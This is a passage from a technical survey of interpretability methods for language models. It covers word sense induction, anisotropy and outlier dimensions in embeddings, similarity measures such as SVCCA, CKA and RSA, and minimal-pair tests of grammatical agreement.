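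Finding word senses without a predefined list is harder. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested systems that group each word's uses by sense. On text with a natural mix of words, no system without dictionary data beat the baseline of putting all of a word's uses in one group. This baseline is strong because many words have only one sense and most others have a dominant one. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, when prompted to do the grouping, scored lower than the specialised systems and sometimes stopped following the task after about 300 examples. Both models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

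A model's vectors may not form neat groups even when accuracy is high. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared pairs of uses in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two vectors for a word differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones, where the model's next-word predictions differed most. Measuring similarity at the last layers can therefore understate how well a model distinguishes two uses. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against assuming that a model's layers progress smoothly from word form to meaning.

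Scott and colleagues then copied the word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue its computation. Copying late-layer vectors strongly changed the predicted next word, so the model uses the remaining difference between them. However, this difference may not be one of sense. These models read from left to right, so in "The bank of the river was muddy" the vector for "bank" can't yet reflect "river". Some of the difference between this vector and the one in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must come from the other words before "bank" and its position in the sentence. Scott and colleagues controlled for word order only when measuring distances between vectors in Llama, not when testing predictions.

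## Measuring the shape of embedding spaces: anisotropy

Many studies of word meaning compare vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Whether a cosine of 0.6 is high depends on how similar unrelated words are in the same space. If the vectors point equally in all directions, the space is isotropic, and random words have an average cosine of 0. In an isotropic space with many dimensions, nearly all pairs lie close to this average. The standard deviation is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For BERT-base's 768 dimensions, this is about 0.036, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be extremely rare. Most language models' embeddings are far from isotropic. They tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy,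 so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity.

### Random words and repeated words

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2, a left-to-right transformer. Anisotropy appeared in every layer except ELMo's context-free input layer and was generally stronger in higher layers. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

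Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector changes with its context, and devised the self-similarity measure that Garí Soler and Apidianaki later used. For a word with the vectors x₁, …, xₙ in n different contexts, this average cosine is:

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σ_{k≠j} cos(xⱼ, xₖ)

In an isotropic space, a self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that context hardly changes a word's vector. But if random words in the same layer have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, the same score means that the word's vectors in different contexts are less alike than those of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted this average from the word's self-similarity.

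The corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have no clearly separate senses. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's vectors vary mainly because its contexts vary, which agrees with Garí Soler and Apidianaki's explanation for ambiguous words.

Intra-sentence similarity measures how alike the words of one sentence are. It is the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector of the sentence:

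IntraSim(s) = (1/n) · Σᵢ cos(s̄, xᵢ)

After the same correction, the similarity between words and their sentence's mean vector rose with depth in ELMo and mostly fell in BERT, though it stayed above 0. In GPT-2 it was near 0 in most layers. The correction is too small for this measure because the mean includes each word's own vector. For example, ten perpendicular vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with their mean. BERT's words may therefore have less in common with their neighbours than the corrected values suggest.

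Ethayarajh also found that, after a similar correction, a single direction explained on average less than 5% of the variation among a word's vectors. Ethayarajh took this as evidence that the models don't simply choose from a fixed list of senses. But vectors can form a group for each sense and still vary widely within each group, as BERT's vectors for "die" seem to do.

### A few very large coordinates

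A high average cosine doesn't require all the dimensions to be similar. Here are four invented words:

| Word | Vector | Standardised vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 10) | (1.41, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1.41, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0, 12) | (−1.41, 0, 1.41) |
| D | (0, −1, 8) | (0, −1.41, −1.41) |

In the first two coordinates, A and B are perpendicular, and A and C are opposite. But all four words have a large third coordinate, so the cosine of A and B is 100/(√101 · √101), or 0.99. Even A and C have a cosine of 0.98.

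Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean over all the words and divides by its standard deviation:

z = (x − μ)/σ

In this example, the three coordinates have means of 0, 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. After standardising, A and B have a cosine of 0, and A and C have a cosine of −0.71. Centring, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, also gives A and B a cosine of 0. But the third coordinate still varies the most, so C and D have a cosine of −0.8, compared with −0.5 after standardising.

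Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that real models resemble this example. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖ ‖v‖), so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine between random words. They tested BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), and XLNet (a transformer that learns to predict words in varying orders).

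| Model and layer | Average cosine of random words | Share from the top dimension (%) | Share from the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3 | 94.5 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1 | 7.7 |

In XLNet's last layer, the largest dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. Timkey and van Schijndel found that average cosine similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer after they removed the five dimensions that contributed most to it. Uses of the same word were then clearly more alike than random words, even in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last-layer vectors depend almost entirely on context was therefore largely an effect of a few dimensions.

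If such a dimension had the same value for every token, it would raise all the cosines but hardly change which pairs are most alike. But the large dimensions vary, often depending on whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the text. In BERT's layer 11, cosines calculated without the top dimension explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosines.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising worked best and helped in every layer except BERT's early ones. After standardising, the upper layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. The low similarity scores that Vulić and colleagues found for BERT's upper layers may therefore be partly due to a few dimensions, rather than to a loss of information about meaning.

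Centring alone did little for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large dimensions vary most. Another correction, which Mu and Viswanath proposed for static embeddings in 2018, also removes the directions u₁, …, u_D along which the centred vectors vary most:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σₖ (uₖ · (x − μ)) uₖ

One suggestion is to remove about one direction per hundred dimensions, or seven for BERT-base. This generally helped, except in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

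Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found separate clusters of vectors and argued that the space looks anisotropic as a whole but is isotropic locally. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, tested this by centring each cluster separately. BERT's and RoBERTa's embeddings became almost isotropic, but GPT-2's did not. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the disagreement over GPT-2 comes from Cai and colleagues' use of cosines. This is plausible because the dot products between different vectors in any centred cluster average close to 0, even if the vectors vary mostly along one direction. A low average cosine after centring is therefore weak evidence of isotropy.

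### Explanations from training and attention

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, attribute anisotropy to the training loss and the large number of rare words. Their models use the same embeddings for input and output words. To predict a word, the model multiplies its final state h by each word's embedding w, and a larger product h · w means a higher probability. Training moves the correct word's embedding towards h and all the others away from it. A rare word is almost never correct, so nearly every update pushes its embedding away from the current h.

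Suppose the only states are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Moving an embedding in the direction (−1, 0) lowers its score in both, so the embeddings of rare words all drift that way and end up close together. If there is a third state at (−1, 0), no direction lowers the score in all three. Gao and colleagues prove that, in general, a direction that lowers the score in every state exists if and only if the convex hull of the states, the smallest convex region that contains them, excludes the origin.

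They then added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average cosine between word embeddings. The penalty improved translation between English and German by about one BLEU point in each direction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty doesn't always prevent the problem.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that rare words can't be the whole explanation. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary, but they were also strongly anisotropic. So were all the speech models tested and two of the four vision transformers. Most convolutional vision networks were close to isotropic.

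Godey and colleagues suspect that attention causes anisotropy. A transformer computes a query vector for each word and a key vector for every word it can attend to, and the dot product of query and key determines how much attention that word gets. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained BERT layer, attention concentrated on fewer words. The same happened during BERT's training, while the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions.

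This alignment can't sharpen attention by itself, because it adds the same amount to every key's score, which doesn't change the attention weights the softmax produces. But a large average query can sharpen attention by magnifying the differences between keys along its direction. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

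Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models in the Pythia family of open language models are isotropic because of how their final normalisation step developed during training. The other two vision transformers in Godey and colleagues' study were also nearly isotropic. Attention may encourage anisotropy, but it doesn't make it inevitable.

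A newer account also starts from word frequency. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that, after the initial phase of training, the embeddings of frequent words moved less than those of rare words in Pythia and SmolLM2 (r ≈ −0.5). The correlation was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a masked encoder. They also found that training updates were unusually large along a few directions in which the model's activations already vary. This could explain how anisotropy grows, but not what starts it.

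### Outliers with a function

Large coordinates distort cosines, but a model may still depend on them. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, traced them to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, the factor and bias for dimensions 308 and 381 were both extreme in at least half the layers. Setting them to zero for both dimensions in all 12 layers, 48 numbers in total, raised the model's loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31.

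Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, zeroed the dimensions that dominate cosines in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, with almost no effect on predictions. The two results are compatible because Kovaleva and colleagues changed every layer at once, and when they changed only BERT's last layer, the damage was also small. The outliers therefore seem to matter mainly for the computation in earlier layers.

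BERT can also learn to work without these two dimensions. Removing them after fine-tuning lowered scores on a set of language-understanding tasks by up to 44 points, but removing them before fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.9.

Recent work on large models focuses on massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a few coordinates, hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, that occur at a single token position and hardly depend on the input. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary outlier dimensions, which extend across many tokens. Massive activations act like a fixed bias and are closely linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

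The size of these very large values varies greatly between models. Li and Subramani measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the layers with very large values, one or two directions accounted for at least half of the variance, whereas hundreds were needed to account for that much in models without such values.

Much of the interest in large activations is practical. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they first drew attention when engineers tried to run models with 8-bit numbers. If the largest activation in a set is 8,000 and the whole set is scaled to integers from −127 to 127, each integer step represents about 63, so every value between −31 and 31 rounds to zero.

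Researchers still dispute whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models with 160 and 290 million parameters, when given a separate, protected channel for their answers, rebuilt the outlier inside it, which suggests that the outlier has a function. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that Park and colleagues (2025) used a different optimiser to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers. Models of that size can evidently work without them, even if standard training keeps producing them.

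### What anisotropy means for models and probes

There is little evidence that anisotropy itself makes a language model worse. Gao and colleagues' penalty improved their models, but other results don't show a consistent link. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined effective rank, roughly the number of directions a set of vectors spreads across. Larger training batches raised effective rank without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered it with inconsistent effects. Bernas and colleagues add that perfect isotropy can conflict with classification, which benefits when vectors of the same class lie together.

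Anisotropy is a greater problem for methods that use raw cosines or distances, such as nearest-neighbour sense labelling, because one large dimension can decide which example is nearest. A linear probe can learn to give that dimension a small weight. In fact, standardising doesn't change what a linear probe can express. If a probe computes Wx + b from the original vector, a probe on the standardised vector z gets the same result with adjusted weights:

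W·diag(σ)·z + (b + Wμ) = W(x − μ) + b + Wμ = Wx + b

Here diag(σ) multiplies each dimension by its standard deviation. The best possible linear probe is therefore equally accurate on both versions.

In practice, the scores can still differ. Very unequal scales slow training, which may stop before it finds the best weights. Many experimenters also penalise large weights, which limits a probe's use of dimensions with small values because those dimensions need large weights to affect the output. Standardising reduces both problems without discarding any dimension that varies. Removing the top directions discards information, so a probe for punctuation or word position could lose accuracy even though the cosines become more meaningful.

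## Comparing whole representations with SVCCA and CKA

Cosine similarity compares two vectors from the same space. Researchers also wanted to compare whole spaces, such as those of the same layer in two networks, or in one network before and after further training. These comparisons need no linguistic labels, but they can't match the spaces coordinate by coordinate, because two networks may have different numbers of units. Even if the networks have the same architecture, the same unit won't necessarily serve the same purpose in both when they start from different random weights.

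The coordinates can even change without affecting the output. Suppose a layer produces vectors X, which the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, the product stays the same, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. The matrix A can reorder the units, rotate the space, or stretch it in some directions more than others. The main similarity measures differ in which of these changes affect their scores.

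### Three measures and a small example

All three measures start by running the same words through both networks. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each word and a column for each unit.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. To compare two networks, it calculates how similar the vectors for every pair of words are within each network, often by cosine, and then correlates the two tables of similarities. It never compares a vector from one network directly with a vector from the other, so their coordinates don't need to match.

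Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which has two steps. A singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each network's vectors vary most, and keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then looks for a direction w in one space and v in the other such that the words' positions along them, Xw and Yv, correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the m correlations:

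ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ)/m

A later variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original vectors.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version first subtracts each unit's mean and then calculates

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

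where ‖M‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the sum of (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ) over all pairs of words, so CKA also compares two tables of similarities, in this case dot products.

Here are two invented networks with two units each:

| Word | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (1, −3) |
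| D | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Compared unit by unit, the networks look unrelated, since their first units have a correlation of 0 and so do their second units. But Y contains the same information as X, with the units swapped and one of them multiplied by 3. All the columns already have a mean of 0. The entries of XᵀX are 4 and 4 on the diagonal, those of YᵀY are 4 and 36, and YᵀX has the entries 4 and 12 off the diagonal. All the other entries are 0, so

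CKA = (4² + 12²) / (√(4² + 4²) · √(4² + 36²)) = 160/204.9 = 0.78

SVCCA gives these networks a score of 1, and RSA with cosines gives them 0.59. The three measures disagree because of the stretched unit:

| Change to one network's vectors | RSA with cosines | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units or rotating the space | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | Same score | Same score | Same score |
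| Adding one vector to every word | Can change | Same score | Same score |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Can change | Same score if it keeps the same directions | Can change |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be sensitive to stretching, because the scale of each direction affects how a network learns. They also prove that no measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can distinguish representations with at least as many independent dimensions as examples.

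To test the measures, they trained ten vision networks from different random starts and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in the other networks. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only 10% and 15% of the time with two versions of SVCCA. CKA had no consistent advantage in Transformers trained to translate. All the measures did far better than chance there, and whether CKA or SVCCA was more accurate depended on where within a layer the vectors came from.

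### Changes during training and between layers

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed an LSTM language model through 50 passes over its training text. They also trained separate LSTM taggers to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic tag, or its topic, defined as the Wikipedia article, out of 100, that the text came from. After each pass, they compared the language model's layers with those of the fully trained taggers. If the language model has learned about parts of speech, its states should resemble those of a tagger trained only to predict them.

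Interpreting the scores required a realistic scale. Two language models that differed only in their random initialization never scored much above 0.64, so this was the practical maximum. Taggers trained on shuffled labels provided the minimum, which was above 0, probably because all the networks processed the same kind of text.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech. Its similarity to the topic tagger was the lowest and took the longest to level off. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech early and topic late. The evidence on topic is weak, because the model stayed less similar to the topic tagger than to one trained on shuffled topics, and the real topic tagger was right only 36% of the time. When the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one, the tagger for broad parts of speech was no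 longer consistently the most similar to the language model.

Ordinary probes on the same language model had fairly stable scores throughout training. Saphra and Lopez take this as a sign that probes are unsuitable for studying how models learn, but the tags may have been decodable from early on while the arrangement of the vectors kept changing.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used PWCCA to study how the training objective affects a Transformer's representations. They trained models with the same architecture, initial weights and English text on translation, left-to-right language modelling, or masked language modelling. Representations differed much more between models with different objectives than between models with the same objective but different random initial weights. The translation and masked models were closer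 to each other than to the left-to-right model, perhaps because both process the whole sentence and focus on the current word instead of the next.

In the translation encoder, the changes between consecutive layers became smaller with depth. The two language models showed no such steady decline. PWCCA doesn't measure what changed, so Voita and colleagues also estimated how much information each vector carries about its input word. In the left-to-right model, this information decreased with depth. In the masked model, it decreased at first but recovered in the top two layers, where the model prepares to predict the word. This may help explain why probes often decode grammar better from BERT's middle layers than from its top ones.

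### One translation model for 103 languages

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) applied SVCCA to a model that translates between English and 102 other languages. They averaged the vectors within each sentence because the words of a sentence and its translation don't correspond one to one. They compared languages on about 3,000 sentences available in all of them.

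Languages from the same family had similar representations, as did languages from the same branch. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even in the input embeddings, although they shared no word pieces because the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian text in Roman script. Script had some influence in the embeddings, but less at the top of the encoder.

When the model translated into English, its representations of the source languages became more similar from layer to layer but never fully merged. When it translated from English, its representations of the same English sentences moved apart depending on the target language. A marker before each sentence specifies the target language, so the encoder can adapt its representations to it. Bisazza and Tump also found that the target language affects what an encoder stores.

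Kudugunta and colleagues then trained the model further on 12 language pairs, one at a time. Representations changed little for languages with a lot of training data and for most languages related to the one in the extra training. The more a language's representations changed, the more its translation score fell. This links the SVCCA scores to the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the change in representations caused the drop. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) adds that this line of work paid little attention to how shared representations help one language benefit from another's training data.

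The absolute scores are hard to interpret. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 between source languages in the early layers. For unrelated random data with p dimensions in each space and n examples, CCA finds an average squared correlation of about p/n. With 1,000 dimensions and 3,000 sentences, this is a third, or an average correlation of about 0.5. Scores at this level could therefore be largely due to chance if SVCCA's first step kept that many dimensions. Chance doesn't explain why related languages score higher than unrelated ones. Chance is also a minor concern for Voita and colleagues, who used more than 100,000 tokens.

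### Different architectures and fine-tuned models

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared versions of ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet on the same treebank sentences. They matched each unit in one layer with the unit in another layer that correlated with it most strongly. These correlations were high between layers of the same model but low between different models. CKA, by contrast, showed considerable similarity between models. The models therefore seem to hold similar information but distribute it differently over their units, as in the invented example.

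Models from the same family were the most alike. Differences in training text could explain part of this, but even untrained models resembled models in their own family more than those in other families, so the architecture also contributes. The training objective seems to matter too, since a Transformer version of ELMo was more similar to its LSTM versions and to GPT than to BERT or XLNet. Lower layers were more alike across models than higher ones, probably because they are closer to the input, which is the same for every model.

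Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, used RSA to compare BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. They calculated the cosine between every pair of 5,000 tokens, about 12.5 million pairs. Fine-tuning on natural language inference or question answering changed mainly the top layers, while fine-tuning on dependency parsing changed the model from about layer 5 upwards.

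Edge probing scores on the same models changed much less. After fine-tuning on inference or question answering, none of the eight scores fell by more than 3 points, while replacing BERT with an untrained copy lowered them by 6 to 41 points. After fine-tuning on parsing, the score for constituents rose by 4.35 points. RSA is sensitive to any change in the similarities between tokens, but a probe's score can stay the same when a change doesn't affect its labels. Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning rearranges the top layers without erasing the grammatical information in them.

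Other studies support this. Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mainly affects the higher layers, and that freezing the lower ones during fine-tuning hardly hurts performance. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves their original arrangement.

### What can distort a score

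None of these scores shows which information two networks share. The scores also often disagree. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports that they can disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites Ding and colleagues and Davari and colleagues for another problem, that CKA can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In the invented example, multiplying a unit by 3 lowers CKA from 1 to 0.78, but dividing the next layer's weights for that unit by 3 leaves the model's output unchanged.

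CKA is also sensitive to a few dominant directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that it can be written as

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² · Σⱼ bⱼ²)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the variances along the main directions of X and Y, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between direction i of X and direction j of Y. A direction with 100 times the variance of another gets 100 times the weight. In the invented example, the stretched unit contributes 144 of the 160 in the numerator. The outlier dimensions of BERT and GPT-2 could dominate a comparison in the same way. However, Wu and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on CKA alone, since they also found similarities between models when they used SVCCA and PWCCA, though smaller ones.

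A single unusual word can have the same effect. Suppose two networks have one unit each, and the units' values for four words are 1, 1, −1, −1 in the first network and 1, −1, 1, −1 in the second. Their CKA is 0. If a fifth word has the value 10 in both networks, CKA rises to 0.91, although the values for the other four words are still uncorrelated. Language models often produce extreme values at the first token of a text, so two models could have a high CKA largely because of that token.

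*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA also overestimates similarity when there are many dimensions and few examples. Each word's dot product with itself then dominates both tables, which makes them look alike. A debiased version of CKA corrects this. RSA avoids the problem by leaving out each word's similarity to itself.

### Testing the measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks for language, images and graphs. Its six tests check, for example, whether models with more similar representations also make more similar predictions, and whether a measure can distinguish models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones. The table gives some results for BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The first and last columns are correlations, and the middle two show how well each measure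 separates groups of models. A perfect score is 1 in every column.

| Measure | Similar predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts in training data | Distance between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

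PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but fails the other tests. This supports Voita and colleagues' use of it to compare neighbouring layers more than to compare training objectives. None of these measures is good at detecting which BERT models had learned a shortcut, although CKA and RSA did so perfectly for an image classifier.

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models. Except for the test that compares layers, the language tests used only the last layer of three fine-tuned models, so the ranking may not hold for other layers or much larger models.

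CKA remains one of the most widely used measures, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Researchers now interpret it more cautiously. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, for instance, uses it only for relative comparisons between layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against reporting only the most similar pair of layers in two models, because the highest of many scores will be high partly by chance.

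Recent studies also test whether models with similar representations behave similarly. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found consistent trends between two language models' CKA and how they interact, using four variants of the measure. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which used CKA to compare all 91 pairs of 14 language models, reports that models can have similar representations but differ in their reasoning.

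## Evidence from behaviour: grammar and psycholinguistic tests

Researchers also tested models' behaviour directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities show whether it rates grammatical sentences as more likely than ungrammatical ones. These tests use no classifier that could have learned the grammar by itself, but they don't show where or in what form the network holds the information.

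### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) contains the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", which becomes ungrammatical if "are" is replaced with "is". The verb should agree with the subject, "keys", but a model that matches it to the nearest noun, the attractor "cabinet", will prefer "is".

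The simplest test gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of the two verbs. Suppose they are 0.04 for "are" and 0.01 for "is". The model has then chosen correctly. Researchers often convert probabilities to surprisal:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Here the surprisal is 4.6 bits for "are" and 6.6 bits for "is".

Another method compares whole sentences by multiplying the probabilities of their words. It works even when the sentences differ in several places, but words after the verb also affect the result. Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.02 and "are" 0.01, but that "numerous" has a probability of 0.001 after "is" and 0.01 after "are". The products are 0.00002 and 0.0001, so the correct sentence gets the higher probability even though the correct verb gets the lower one.

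A third method keeps the verb the same and changes the words before it. For example, it compares the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability after "The key to the cabinet". Since both probabilities are for the same verb, the general frequency of "are" can't determine which is higher.

### Agreement in real and nonsense sentences

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. A small LSTM trained specifically to predict the verb's number was wrong 0.83% of the time, and an LSTM language model was wrong 6.78% of the time. But most of these sentences are easy. A network trained on the same task but given only the common nouns was wrong only 4.2% of the time.

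Attractors made the task much harder. With four attractors, the specially trained LSTM was wrong 17.6% of the time, and the language model did worse than chance. Even a Google language model with a billion parameters was wrong 28.5% of the time with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM doesn't learn agreement from language modelling alone.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) came to a different conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Their more carefully tuned LSTM performed nearly as well as the specially trained network on Linzen and colleagues' sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues later examined this same LSTM.

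They also wanted to rule out help from meaning. A model might choose "bark" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because neighbourhoods don't bark. They therefore replaced the content words in each test sentence with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The table compares the LSTM with a 5-gram model, which relies on counts of sequences of up to five words.

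| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original (%) | LSTM, nonsense (%) | 5-gram, original (%) | 5-gram, nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, so the LSTM was within three points of them on both. The speakers' drop of about six points suggests that part of the LSTM's drop comes from the sentences themselves. The English scores are less reliable because the test has few English sentences and some are ambiguous.

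### Sentences from templates

Difficult constructions are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. They compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the two whole sentences in each pair, and asked people to choose the more acceptable one. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested BERT on most of the same material by hiding the word that differs between the two sentences and comparing the probabilities of the two candidates.

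| Construction | Grammatical example | LSTM (%) | BERT-base (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Agreement in a subordinate clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99 | 83 | 93 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 89 | 85 |
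| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 84 | 95 | 78 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself | 55 | 80 | 87 |
| Negative polarity item | No students have ever lived here | 40 | – | 98 |

The LSTM's accuracy across object relative clauses was 50%, the same as chance, but its errors followed a pattern. In sentences with an animate subject and the word "that", the LSTM was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular and 18% when the subject was plural and the attractor singular. Attractors caused errors, and the model was also biased towards singular verbs.

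BERT did much better on the hard constructions. On the Wikipedia sentences, its accuracy was 96% to 97% whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, BERT-base scored 83% and the larger BERT 80%. The comparison with the LSTM favours BERT because it had more training text and could also read the words after the verb. Goldberg also had to leave out verbs that BERT's vocabulary doesn't contain as single words, and these verbs tend to be rarer.

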